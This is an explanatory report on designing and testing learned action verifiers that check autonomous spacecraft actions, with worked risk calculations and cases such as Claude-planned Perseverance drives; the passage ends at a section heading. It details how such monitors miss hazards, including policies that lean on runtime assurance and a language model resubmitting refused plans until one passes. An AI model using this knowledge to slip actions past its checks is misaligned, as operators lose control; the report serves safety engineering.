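# Testing Learned Action Verifiers for Autonomous Spacecraft

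## What an action verifier does aboard a spacecraft

An action verifier is onboard software that checks each action a spacecraft's autonomy proposes and accepts or refuses it before the spacecraft acts. Mission engineers are interested in this check because neural networks and language models are beginning to choose actions in orbit and on other planets, and nobody can fully predict what these programs will do in unfamiliar conditions. Some verifiers apply rules written by engineers. A learned verifier is instead trained on many actions from simulated flights, along with their consequences, and in flight it estimates whether the next action would end badly. It can therefore learn the simulator's errors, and a test that uses the same simulator may not expose them.

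### From telemetry to thruster

One example is the inspector satellite, a small craft that flies around a dead or damaged satellite and photographs it. Pilone and Bucchioni (2026), in *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well*, simulated one at an altitude of 400 km. Its target was a sphere with a radius of 50 m, and the keep-out zone extended 10 m beyond the sphere. In one version of the study, the control program could change the inspector's velocity every ten seconds. Suppose this program proposes a short burn towards the target for a closer look.

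The proposal depends on telemetry, the stream of sensor readings and equipment status from which the onboard computer estimates position, speed, fuel and battery charge. Errors at this stage affect every later step. In one of Pilone and Bucchioni's experiments, the planner's record of the inspector's position did not account for drift. The planner therefore calculated each transfer from the wrong starting point, and the inspector entered the keep-out zone in 32.5% of episodes. A verifier that read the same record would probably have accepted many of those transfers.

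The *policy* proposes an action based on the estimated state. It can be a planner, a neural network or a language model. On the inspector, it is a neural network that computes a thrust command from the current position and the parts of the target still to be photographed. The verifier receives both the state and the command. If it accepts the command, the flight software converts it into signals for the thrusters, the thrusters fire, the sensors measure the result, and the loop begins again.

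If the verifier refuses an action, the spacecraft needs something else to do, called the *backup action*. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, who took a neural attitude controller from simulation to a CubeSat in orbit, describe two common forms in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026). A satellite can enter safe mode, in which it turns its solar panels to the Sun and contacts the ground, or it can hand over to a simpler controller that engineers already trust. For the inspector, the backup might be a braking burn. Cancelling the proposed burn is not always enough, because orbital motion keeps carrying the inspector onward after it stops thrusting, possibly into the target.

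*Runtime assurance* is the general name for monitoring a controller in operation and overriding it when it nears a safety limit. A satellite that turns its telescope aside before the Sun enters the field of view, whatever the policy has commanded, is using it. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, an account of a US Air Force research programme, write the simplest version as a switch:

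- u_act = u_des, if the path that u_des produces stays within the safe set;
- u_act = u_b, otherwise.

Here u_des is the command the policy outputs, u_b is the command from the verified backup controller, and u_act is the command that reaches the spacecraft. The safe set contains every state that satisfies a list of inequalities. The programme enforced 14 constraints, including a minimum distance from other craft, a minimum battery charge, a limit on fuel use and a ban on pointing sensitive sensors at the Sun. Other forms of runtime assurance adjust the command, for instance by reducing a burn to the largest safe size. An action verifier in the strict sense only accepts or rejects commands, so it corresponds to the test in the first line of the switch.

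In the 2026 framework, a mission planner sets tasks, further layers turn tasks into routes and routes into trajectories, and only the lowest layer commands thrusters or reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn a satellite). A verifier can be placed at any of these layers, and its position limits what it can prevent. A verifier that checks only waypoints can reject a destination, but it cannot directly limit torque or speed along the way, so it has to reject more than necessary.

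### Where conventional fault protection acts

Spacecraft had automatic protection long before anyone proposed flying a neural network. *core Flight System (cFS) Limit Checker (LC)*, which documents a component of NASA's reusable flight software, describes the usual pattern. The program compares telemetry values with preset thresholds. When a value violates a threshold, the program issues a message and may start a stored sequence of commands. In *Scenario*, a tutorial for NASA's small-satellite simulator NOS3, the user builds an example in which a watchpoint tests a value, an actionpoint links the result to a response, and the stored sequence resets the spacecraft after a device fault.

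*Learning in Orbit* (2026), the report of a mission that trained an AI model aboard a spacecraft, lists similar protections on the flight computer. A hardware timer resets the processor if the lowest-priority task goes ten seconds without checking in. Crossing a threshold for battery voltage, battery temperature or avionics temperature can trigger safe mode, which switches off the payloads and disables the scheduler.

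These mechanisms respond to the measured consequences of actions. They would not flag the burn towards the target, because every reading is still within limits at that moment. This often does no harm when the quantity being monitored changes slowly. For example, engineers can set a battery threshold with some margin, so that the satellite has time to shed load. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of the field, adds that learned fault detectors can pick up a weak trend before any reading crosses a threshold, though the usual response is still to fall back to a known-safe configuration until ground controllers can check.

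Motion near another object leaves less room for error. Suppose the inspector is 50 m from the edge of the keep-out zone and its thrusters can slow it at 0.01 m/s², ignoring orbital drift. Its stopping distance is the square of its closing speed divided by twice that deceleration. At 1 m/s, it needs 50 m to stop. If the proposed burn raises the closing speed to 1.2 m/s, it needs 72 m, and even with full braking straight after the burn it crosses the boundary at about 0.66 m/s. If the inspector coasted instead, an alarm at the boundary would sound about 42 seconds after the burn, long after entry had become unavoidable.

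That burn is a *hazardous action*, meaning one after which even the backup can no longer prevent a defined failure. Whether an action is hazardous depends partly on the backup: with thrusters twice as strong, the inspector would stop in 36 m and the same burn would be safe. Whether an action is hazardous also depends on which failures the engineers have defined. A burn that avoids the target but leaves too little fuel to return is hazardous only if they have defined running out of fuel as a failure.

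A *rollout*, a simulated continuation of the flight after an action, can show in advance whether that action is hazardous. For the inspector, the computer would simulate the burn, then full braking for the next two minutes, and check whether the spacecraft enters the zone. Accepting the 1.2 m/s burn would be a *miss*, and a verifier's miss rate is the share of hazardous actions that it accepts. Refusing a burn to 0.8 m/s, from which the inspector could stop in 32 m, would be a *false refusal*. The inspector would then lose photographs and perhaps use some extra fuel. If the backup is safe mode, it would do no useful work until ground controllers restarted the mission.

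### Why the ground cannot approve every action

For most of the history of spaceflight, the verifier was a person. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) proposes a scale of autonomy. At level 0, operators on the ground decide every action except the automatic switch to safe mode. At level 3, the spacecraft may act on its own plans for faults and risks without approval, but it still sends mission-level plans to operators.

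Many missions remain near the lower end. *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (2026) describes a NASA observatory whose operators upload time-tagged command sequences. After the checkout period, they expect to send commands in real time mainly in contingencies. They review telemetry during and after ground contacts. If the spacecraft exceeds a critical limit between contacts, it points itself at the Sun in a slow roll and, if necessary, powers down its payload. This arrangement suits an observatory because people can plan its activities in advance.

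Review by ground controllers suits an inspector spacecraft badly. Over an orbit of about 92 minutes, a policy that chooses every ten seconds makes some 550 decisions, and a satellite in low orbit may be in contact with a given station for only a small part of that time. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that passes of the German nanosatellite InnoCube lasted about 12 minutes at most. More ground stations or relay satellites would shorten the gaps, but a controller would still have little time to study a burn whose consequences arrive in 42 seconds. Collision is a known risk in close approaches. In 2005 the DART mission, an attempt at autonomous rendezvous, ended when a series of faults led the spacecraft to collide with its target.

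Farther from Earth, the delay comes from the signal's travel time, which extra antennas can't reduce. NASA's software engineering handbook says communication delays on interplanetary missions may prevent ground controllers from intervening in real time. Mars is on average 225 million km from Earth, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to travel one way and about 25 minutes for a round trip.

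*'Without a single command from the ground'* (Wall, 2026) describes Autonomy-1, a mission planned for 2027 by AstroForge, a Californian asteroid-mining company. The spacecraft is meant to complete its whole programme without commands from Earth after it separates from the rocket. The Ukrainian translation of the article on Футуро gives the details. A decision-making system called Solo will run on top of AstroForge's existing deterministic flight software in Earth orbit, and the spacecraft will send telemetry to the ground. Solo was to fly first on DeepSpace-2, an asteroid mission due for launch in late 2026, in shadow mode, which means it would process the spacecraft's data and make decisions that do not take effect.

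Autonomy-1 is still only planned, and the company's previous spacecraft, Odin, was lost in 2025 after communication problems. It is a useful case anyway, because a mission of this kind has no person to notice a bad decision and countermand it. Any check on Solo's actions will have to be aboard at launch. The article does not specify what, if anything, will examine those actions before the flight software executes them.

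### Three kinds of verifier

The oldest kind of verifier is a set of fixed rules. Pilone and Bucchioni added a rule-based filter to their policies that keeps the inspector's closing speed low enough for it to brake before the keep-out zone. The filter applies the stopping-distance calculation above to every command before the command takes effect. It changes unsafe commands as little as possible, whereas a strict verifier would refuse them. The inspector entered the zone in 33% of simulated episodes without the filter and in none of 2,000 with it, which puts the true rate with the filter below 0.15% at 95% confidence. The filtered inspector still photographed 99.2% of the target on average.

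No learned method in these studies has a comparable record. However, the result holds for the simulated dynamics and for a failure that one short formula can describe. Hobbs and colleagues point out in their framework that engineers cannot always write a formula for what they want to avoid. A power shortage that develops from heater use, pointing and an ageing battery together would be difficult to describe this way.

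A second kind of verifier simulates each action before it is taken and refuses the action if the simulation ends in a failure. It can cover any failure that the simulator represents, without a separate formula for each. However, it takes computing time on processors much weaker than those on the ground, and it depends on the simulator's accuracy. The approach has reached orbit in at least one form. The company Sedaro reports that it uplinked a simulator-based autonomy program to a NOVI Space satellite and ran it on the onboard computer.

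The third kind, which this report covers, is a predictor trained on past simulations. The computationally intensive rollouts are run on the ground before launch, and the spacecraft carries only a network trained to estimate their outcome. A small network can run fast enough on a modest flight processor. Many such predictors build on a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the text-based version as a function that maps a state and a candidate action to a description of the next state, and reports its use as a verifier for language-model agents.

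*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how researchers train a safety filter on top of a world model. They first fit the world model to recorded successes and failures. The filter then learns by trial and error within the model's predictions, without using the real system or even the original simulator. Errors in the world model can therefore cause the filter to miss some hazards.

Pilone and Bucchioni found such an error. One of their agents, which learned its policy inside a world model, used 22 to 33 m/s of fuel (engineers measure fuel by the change in speed it can produce), while a differently trained agent needed less than 6. When they cut the thrust in the model's inputs by 72%, the predicted reward hardly changed, so the model was in effect leaving out fuel use. The model was used for a policy, not a verifier, but a verifier built on it would presumably accept actions that use up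 the spacecraft's fuel.

False refusals arise because a learned filter groups together situations that look alike in its internal representation. If a group contains both safe and unsafe actions, the filter can exclude the unsafe ones only by refusing them all. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proves that if a filter accepts no unsafe action in the data, the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse is the share that falls in these mixed groups.

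Using a learned verifier therefore has to be justified by comparison with the other two. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) compared them directly on simulated robot arms, in decisions where the policy's first choice was unsafe and the alternatives included both safe and unsafe actions. The best learned predictor picked a safe alternative 56% of the time, against 39% for chance, which was not enough to replace an exact simulator. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions in its training data were of this difficult type, so better data might narrow the difference. The exact simulator could not help when every candidate action was unsafe. On one set of tasks, all 64 candidates were unsafe in 43% of the decisions where the first choice was unsafe, and only a backup could have helped in those cases.

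Designers can also combine a learned verifier with a fixed rule. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a learned model ranks the candidate actions, and the choice then passes through a fixed, model-based shield outside the learned software, backed by a series of fallbacks. On a satellite, the fixed rule would cover the distances and angles for which a formula exists, and the learned verifier would cover the rest. A test of the combination has to measure how much the learned verifier adds, since the fixed rule may be preventing most of the accidents.

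### The Perseverance drives

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes on Mars that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had planned. This is the best-documented case of a language model's plan going through such checks before being sent to another planet. For the previous 28 years, human drivers had planned every rover route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart, and sent it to Mars. They were cautious because a rover can get stuck for good, as Spirit did in a sand trap in 2009.

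JPL, which operates the rover, reports in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that Claude worked from high-resolution orbital images and slope data. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first supplied data and experience from years of driving. Claude then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the rover's command format, built the route from ten-metre segments, and revised its waypoints after critiquing its own draft.

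The engineers ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL describes this step as a way to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic writes that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. One run could do both, but a command can be valid for the flight software and still lead the rover into soft sand, so the number of variables is weak evidence that the simulation also checked the route.

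The human drivers had images from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen. These images showed the sand ripples along a narrow corridor on the route more clearly than the pictures from orbit did, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic calls the changes minor. Neither organisation reports that the simulation had flagged the corridor, or what would have happened on the original route, so the correction shows that Claude lacked information but cannot be counted as preventing an accident.

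The rover drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second, and the second drive took two and a half hours. A signal from Earth then took about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody on Earth could have steered it. Between waypoints the rover relied on AutoNav, an older onboard system that avoids obstacles but has only the view from the rover's position and cannot plan far ahead.

In this arrangement, Claude was the policy, and the verifier was a simulation and a group of experienced drivers. The drivers were on Earth with time to think, and they could change the plan while the rover stood still. An inspector in orbit cannot stand still while its plan is changed. The digital twin's miss rate cannot be calculated from two successful drives, because there is no record of how many hazardous routes it received or how many it would have caught. A learned verifier trained in that simulation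 could have learned about the sand ripples only if someone had first put them into the simulated terrain.

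## Stating the safety claim as numbers that can be tested

No test could refute the claim that "the verifier makes operations safe", because it leaves open what counts as unsafe and how often an unsafe action may get through. A testable claim names the failures that the verifier should prevent, the mission phase, the version of the policy, the fault conditions, the period and the risk that the mission's owner will tolerate. For an invented inspection satellite, it might read as follows:

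> While the satellite inspects its target under policy version 3, with no more than one sensor or thruster out of order, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one hazardous action within 24 months is at most 1%. An action is hazardous if, after it, the backup can no longer prevent a collision, exposure of the camera to the Sun or a drained battery.

### From a hazard analysis to numerical limits

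Engineers usually get the list of failures from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause a loss. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with another while runtime assurance guarded against collisions. They identified five kinds of loss, including injury, damage to an aircraft and a failed mission. They then listed six conditions that could lead to those losses, such as flying too close to another aircraft, and wrote a constraint to prevent each one. They expressed the separation constraint as a formula in which the distance between the two aircraft, minus the minimum safe distance, must not be negative.

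The US Air Force programme on satellite autonomy took the same approach. Hobbs and colleagues list 11 kinds of constraint traced to a hazard analysis, and report that the formal meaning of these constraints varied with the use case and how they were enforced. The wording of a constraint is therefore not enough to test against.

The battery must hold enough charge to keep essential equipment running. In *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) set the minimum at 1 kJ for a simulated CubeSat that draws 15 W, enough for 67 seconds. Their simulation assumed that the Earth never blocks the Sun. But a satellite in a typical 90-minute low orbit spends about 30 minutes in darkness, according to *Satellite Intelligence*, a survey of AI aboard satellites by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026). The CubeSat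 would need about 27 kJ to get through that period. A verifier could accept an action that leaves 5 kJ in the battery just before an eclipse, and a test in the simulation without eclipses would count that decision as correct.

To protect a camera from the Sun, McQuinn and colleagues require the angle between the sensor's axis and the Sun to stay above half the sensor's field of view plus a buffer. With a field of view of 60° and a buffer of 10°, the limit is 40°. The spacecraft in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) has a field of view of 20° and the same buffer, so its limit is 20° by the same formula. An action that leaves the camera 30° from the Sun is therefore a failure on the first spacecraft but acceptable on the second. The definition of failure may also need a duration. In their aircraft analysis, Hobbs and colleagues note that crossing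 the lead aircraft's wake quickly may do no harm, while staying in it can lead to wear and loss of control.

The multiagent study gives the inspecting spacecraft a radius of 5 m and its target a radius of 10 m, so they collide when their centres come within 15 m of each other. The study also limits the spacecraft's drift with its thrusters off over the next 500 seconds, which is less than a tenth of an orbit. According to *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023), such a check guarantees safety for all time only if the period is infinite. The definition of a recoverable state in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* avoids this problem by requiring the backup to end in a region where it can stay indefinitely without a failure. For an inspecting spacecraft, that region could be a closed ellipse around the target, on which it can remain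 without using fuel.

Hazard analysis also shows that a verifier can miss some hazards. In the method used for the aircraft, a command can be unsafe because the controller gives it in the wrong situation, omits it when it is needed, gives it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or too short a time. A verifier examines only the actions the policy proposes. If the policy never proposes a necessary braking burn, the verifier has nothing to refuse, and the inspector coasts into the target. The safety claim should therefore count waiting as an action, so that the verifier has to check it at every decision.

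### Phase, policy and faults

The aircraft analysis covers only the time between an engineer switching the network on and switching it off. It assumes daylight, clear weather and no nearby traffic except a photo aircraft. If anything else happens, the human pilots take over. A satellite has no pilot aboard, so its safety claim also has to specify what the spacecraft does, such as entering safe mode, when it leaves the tested conditions.

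The claim should state the policy version because a verifier's results may not carry over to another policy. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) warns that its measures of a monitor's performance hold only for the model and operating conditions tested. The Air Force programme found that agents trained with runtime assurance came to depend on it in risky states, unless the training penalised them for each intervention. An updated policy may therefore propose more hazardous actions because the check is there.

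The safety claim also depends on the system's settings. During the mission, operators can use the programme's prototype interface to change a safety limit's value, lower its priority or turn it off. After any of these changes, the claim applies to a different system from the one engineers tested.

### The risk equation

Suppose the policy proposes a certain number of actions during the mission. Multiplying by the share that is hazardous gives the number of hazardous actions that reach the verifier. Multiplying again by the miss rate gives the number that it is expected to let through:

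expected hazardous actions executed = actions proposed × share hazardous × miss rate on those hazards

The miss rate has to apply to the hazards that this policy produces in flight. A rate measured on randomly chosen actions may be much too low, particularly if the policy and the verifier make the same errors.

Suppose a satellite's policy proposes 3,000 actions a month, of which 1 in 1,000 is hazardous. That makes 72 hazardous actions in 24 months. If the verifier misses 2% of hazardous actions, the expected number executed is 72 × 0.02 = 1.44. The chance that it catches all 72 is 0.98^72, or about 23%, so the chance that at least one is executed is about 77%. For a miss rate m, that chance is 1 − (1 − m)^72.

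| Miss rate | Expected hazardous actions executed in 24 months | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 1.44 | 77% |
| 0.1% | 0.072 | 7% |
| 0.014% | 0.010 | 1% |

To meet the claim's 1% limit, the verifier may miss no more than about one hazard in 7,200. Showing that it meets this rate would require testing it on more than 20,000 hazardous cases without a miss.

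Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is almost useless for judging whether a verifier stops hazards. A verifier that accepts every action stops none, yet it is right about 2,997 of the 3,000 actions each month, an accuracy of 99.9%. A verifier with a miss rate of 2% and a false-refusal rate of 2% stops 98% of the hazards but has a lower accuracy, 98%.

Even the miss rate can be misleading if it combines all types of failure. Suppose 60 of the 72 hazardous actions threaten the battery, nine threaten the camera and three would cause a collision. A verifier could miss 0.5% of the battery hazards, 2% of the camera hazards and 32% of the collision hazards, and its overall miss rate would still be 2%. The claim needs a separate miss rate for each type of failure, especially rare ones that would end the mission.

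The 77% figure assumes that each hazard has the same 2% chance of getting through, whatever happened to the others. The expected number of 1.44 does not need this assumption. In flight, misses may cluster, because one faulty sensor can hide many hazards from the verifier. In an extreme case, one satellite in 50 has a fault that makes its verifier miss all 72 hazards, and the other 49 miss none. The average miss rate is still 2% and the expected number is still 1.44 per satellite, but the chance that a given satellite executes any hazardous action is only 2%. Clustering lowers that chance but makes the estimate fragile, because a test campaign that left out the faulty sensor would measure a miss rate of zero.

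The claim also has to define what counts as one action. A policy that commands the thrusters every ten seconds makes about 260,000 proposals a month, and during a single bad approach the verifier may miss dozens of hazardous proposals for the same reason. If the policy proposed whole manoeuvres instead, the same approach would count as one miss.

### What false refusals cost

With a false-refusal rate of 2%, the invented satellite's verifier refuses about 60 of the 2,997 safe actions each month and nearly all of the three hazardous ones, so only about 5% of its refusals are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

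The harm from a false refusal depends on what the backup does. Two false refusals a day are probably acceptable if each one only delays a photograph, but not if each one triggers safe mode.

Refusals can also be dangerous, because the backup can fail. The risk equation leaves this out because it assumes that the backup always works. At these rates, the satellite uses its backup about 1,500 times in 24 months. If the backup fails once in 10,000 uses, the expected number of failures is 0.15, which is 15 times what the 1% limit allows, even if the verifier misses no hazards. Reducing false refusals can therefore improve safety more than reducing misses, and the claim should include the risk from the backup.

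### What a simulator check can guarantee

Lin and colleagues describe an arrangement that appears to avoid these calculations. A language model proposes a sequence of commands, and deterministic tools, such as a digital twin, check whether the sequence is physically feasible. If a manoeuvre breaks a thermal or trajectory limit in the simulation, the error log goes back to the language model, which revises its proposal. Flight software or ground operators give the final authorisation, using safety classes that engineers set in advance. Lin and colleagues say the arrangement "programmatically guarantees that only physically verified, schema-compliant commands" reach this last stage.

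Software can guarantee that no command bypasses the simulator, but the safety of the commands that pass depends on whether the simulator starts from the correct state, models the spacecraft correctly and checks for every relevant failure. Space agencies have lost conventional spacecraft when these conditions did not hold.

The Japanese astronomy satellite Hitomi broke up in 2016 after errors in both its state estimate and its thruster settings. According to *Japan Abandons All Hope of Saving Ailing Hitomi Astronomy Satellite*, Hitomi's attitude control system wrongly determined after a manoeuvre that the satellite was rotating. A simulator that started from this estimate would probably have approved a correction for a rotation that did not exist. The survey similarly warns that a record of the spacecraft's orbital state becomes invalid as soon as the spacecraft changes its trajectory.

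Hitomi's computers later put the satellite into safe hold and fired its thrusters to stabilise it. Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* reports that the firings made the satellite rotate faster because of a bad setting in the thruster system. Ground controllers had updated the thruster parameters on 28 February to account for the satellite's new mass properties. A simulator with the same bad setting would have predicted that the firings would slow the rotation. Lin and colleagues recommend tests with real hardware partly because no software model fully reproduces effects such as thermal behaviour. That advice is hard to reconcile with a guarantee based on simulation alone.

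An incomplete list of failures contributed to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor in 2006. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* explains that the orbiter turned to an angle that exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, which eventually led to both batteries being depleted. The orbiter's programmed safety response did not ensure that its orientation was thermally safe. A verifier that simulated battery charge but not battery temperature could have approved the same turn. The investigation board planned to recommend that other missions check their contingency modes for overheating, and the same check would be useful when choosing a verifier's backup.

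These losses show that the state estimate, the model and the list of failures each need their own test. Neither spacecraft carried an action verifier of the kind in the survey, so the losses cannot be used to estimate how often such a verifier would fail.

Letting the language model revise refused plans also increases the risk, because a hazardous plan gets several chances to pass. Suppose the model submits five versions of a plan, all hazardous, and the verifier has an independent 2% chance of missing each. The chance that it accepts at least one is 9.6%. If this happened with all 72 hazardous plans, the satellite would execute about seven of them instead of 1.44. The number of actions in the risk equation therefore has to include every resubmission.

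### A fallible verifier or fixed limits

A verifier can be useful without a guarantee. Guerin and colleagues divide the hazard of an unmonitored system into the part that a monitor removes and the part that remains. A monitor that catches only some errors still reduces the total hazard if its interventions create less hazard than they remove.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports measurements of a vision system used in landing. The unmonitored system made errors on roughly 20% of the images. Three monitors together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost (a measure of lost useful operation) of about 0.3. This reduced the hazard, but with a large loss of useful operation. The hazard measure counts errors in images rather than accidents. When the researchers corrupted the images, the total hazard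 rose above its original level for every type and severity of corruption, so the result for clean images can't support a claim about a degraded camera.

Without a verifier, the invented satellite would execute a hazardous action about every ten days. With a verifier that has a miss rate of 2%, it would do so about once in 17 months. Few engineers would choose to fly that policy without the verifier, but the miss rate is still far too high for a 24-month mission that a single collision would end. If each hazardous action caused only a temporary loss of data, the expected 1.44 such actions over the mission might be acceptable.

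The opposing view is that only explicit limits should have the power to stop an action, because engineers can inspect a formula and it does not depend on training data. In their 2026 testing framework, Hobbs and colleagues use learned "watchdogs" to predict when performance will deteriorate, and runtime assurance to enforce hard limits. They consider formal proofs about neural networks impractical for complex spacecraft control, because the methods only handle small state spaces and short periods. The Air Force programme did obtain such a proof for a network that docks one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. It proved that the network would eventually dock from anywhere within a bounded region, and never above a safe speed.

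Explicit limits can also fail, especially when several apply at once. McQuinn and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations, each 2,000 seconds long, of a filter enforcing limits on a satellite's pointing, temperature, battery charge and rotation. The filter had the satellite's exact state, nothing disturbed the satellite, and no controller was issuing commands. Even so, 84 runs (1.68%) broke at least one limit, and more than half of those broke several. About half of the failed runs broke the Sun limit, and 38% broke the battery limit. The count excludes violations of the communication limit, which the researchers allowed when limits conflicted. When the filter found no solution, the simulation passed the original command through unchanged.

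Many of these runs started close to a limit, so 1.68% does not estimate the failure rate in flight. The result still contrasts with Pilone and Bucchioni's rule for a single keep-out zone, which had no violations in 2,000 episodes. The case for explicit limits is strongest where one formula covers the failure and no other limit conflicts with it.

By the risk equation, a mission that also uses fixed limits can tolerate a higher miss rate from its learned verifier. If fixed limits stop 65 of the invented satellite's 72 hazardous actions, only seven depend on the learned verifier, and the miss rate that keeps the total risk at 1% rises from 0.014% to about 0.14%. Those seven are likely to be the hazards that engineers could not describe with a formula, and they may well be the hardest to recognise. A miss rate measured on all 72 would therefore be a poor guide to them, so the claim for the learned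 verifier should cover only the hazards that get past the fixed limits.

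## Training the verifier in simulation and setting its threshold

Engineers build a learned verifier in five steps, and they repeat the first three many thousands of times in a simulator:

1. Choose a state of the spacecraft and an action.
2. Simulate the action and then the backup, until the spacecraft fails or reaches a condition in which it can stay indefinitely.
3. Label the action safe if the spacecraft reached such a condition without a failure, and hazardous otherwise.
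4. Train a neural network to compute a danger score from the state and the action.
5. Use separate data to choose a threshold. In flight, the verifier refuses any action whose score reaches it.

### Labelling actions by rollout

For the inspector satellite 50 m from its keep-out zone, this procedure labels a burn to 1.2 m/s hazardous and a burn to 0.8 m/s safe. Each label is correct only if the backup behaves in flight as it did in the simulation. At 0.9 m/s the inspector needs 40.5 m to stop, so the rollout ends 9.5 m short of the zone and the burn is labeled safe. If the real thrusters start braking 20 seconds late, the inspector first coasts another 18 m and ends up inside the zone, but the verifier would have learned to accept that burn.

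The failure check can also be incomplete. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian simulated a ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. Each action is five pushes on the ball, and the backup is to brake. They recorded 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each. An action was hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking, as it did in 16.8% of the actions. They also checked in 2,500 rollouts whether ten braking actions were enough, and in all of them the ball stopped and touched nothing afterwards. But their first labels left out contacts during the pushes. They trained every network on those labels and used the corrected ones only for the evaluation. A satellite team could make the same mistake by checking for a collision only after a burn has ended.

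### The safety value function

A yes-or-no label does not show how close an action came to failure. Many learned verifiers therefore compute a *safety value*, which *When World Models Lie* defines as follows:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(z') }

- z is the learned representation of the current situation, a list of numbers to which a network called an encoder reduces the camera images and sensor readings.
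- l(z) is the present margin. It is negative if the spacecraft is already in a failure and positive otherwise. For the inspector, it could be the distance to the keep-out zone in metres.
- z' is the representation that the world model predicts after action a, and V(z') is the safety value there.
- The maximum over a assumes that the spacecraft takes the safest available action from now on.
- The minimum keeps whichever is smaller, the present margin or the best future value, so the worst moment on the path sets the result.

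V(z) is therefore the smallest margin on the safest path from z. At 50 m from the zone, the inspector's present margin is 50 at any speed. If braking is the safest action, V is 18 at 0.8 m/s, because the inspector stops 18 m short of the zone. At 1.2 m/s it would stop 22 m inside the zone, so V is −22 and failure is unavoidable. The verifier predicts the state after the proposed action, computes V for that state, and refuses the action if V is too low.

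The equation defines V in terms of itself, so training starts from a rough guess and adjusts it until the two sides agree. To make this process converge, researchers usually train a modified version:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of V(z') }

The discount γ is slightly below 1. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) used 0.98 in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. Each step back from a failure adds a little of the present margin, so a distant failure lowers V less than a near one. For the inspector at 1.2 m/s, a discount of 0.98 and ten-second steps raise V from −22 to about −16. With one-second steps, the failure is ten times as many steps away and V is about +13. A verifier with a threshold of zero would then accept the burn, so engineers have to set the threshold from data.

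The maximum creates another difference from the rollout labels because it assumes the best possible response, and the spacecraft's actual backup may be worse. Huriot and colleagues write that their method does not certify the learned backup. If safe mode is the backup, the labels should come from simulations of safe mode.

### What the learned representation loses

An encoder that reduces images to a few hundred numbers must discard some information, and its usual training does not favour keeping what matters for safety. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a common training method that rewards representations whose next value is easy to predict. The proof considers a system in which one part settles by itself and another grows unless a controller corrects it. An encoder that keeps only the settling part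 can make perfect predictions and reach the lowest possible training error, even though its representation omits the part that could destroy the system.

A verifier that works from such a representation can fail without warning. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) built a system with two quantities and an encoder that keeps only the first. The world model predicts that quantity exactly, so its measured error is always zero, even if the second grows without limit. One run stays safe forever and another fails, but both produce the same representations and commands, so no monitor that receives only those can distinguish them. On a spacecraft, an encoder might similarly keep position and attitude but drop the temperature of a tank whose heater has stuck on.

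That result applies only if the missing quantity grows by itself, leaves no trace in the representation and can reduce safety without limit. If the quantity settles instead, a safety margin can compensate for it. The margin has one part for the world model's error and another for how much safety varies among states that the encoder maps to the same representation. In tests of learned encoders on a simulated cart balancing a pole, the second part indicated which encoders gave a useful guarantee, but the model error did not. Low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a verifier's representation is adequate.

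Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, produced the failure on hardware. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and its safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with infrared and colour cameras, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials with the colour camera alone. A classifier using colour images still labelled 87% of a separate set of test images correctly, because most of them were safe. A better measure than accuracy is the share of uncertainty about overheating that the images remove, which Kim and colleagues estimated at 22% for colour and 80% for infrared.

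As a remedy, they trained a world model to reconstruct the infrared images from colour images alone. This method would suit a simulator, where every temperature is available. With only the colour camera, the resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared input.

### Overlap, and the false refusals it forces

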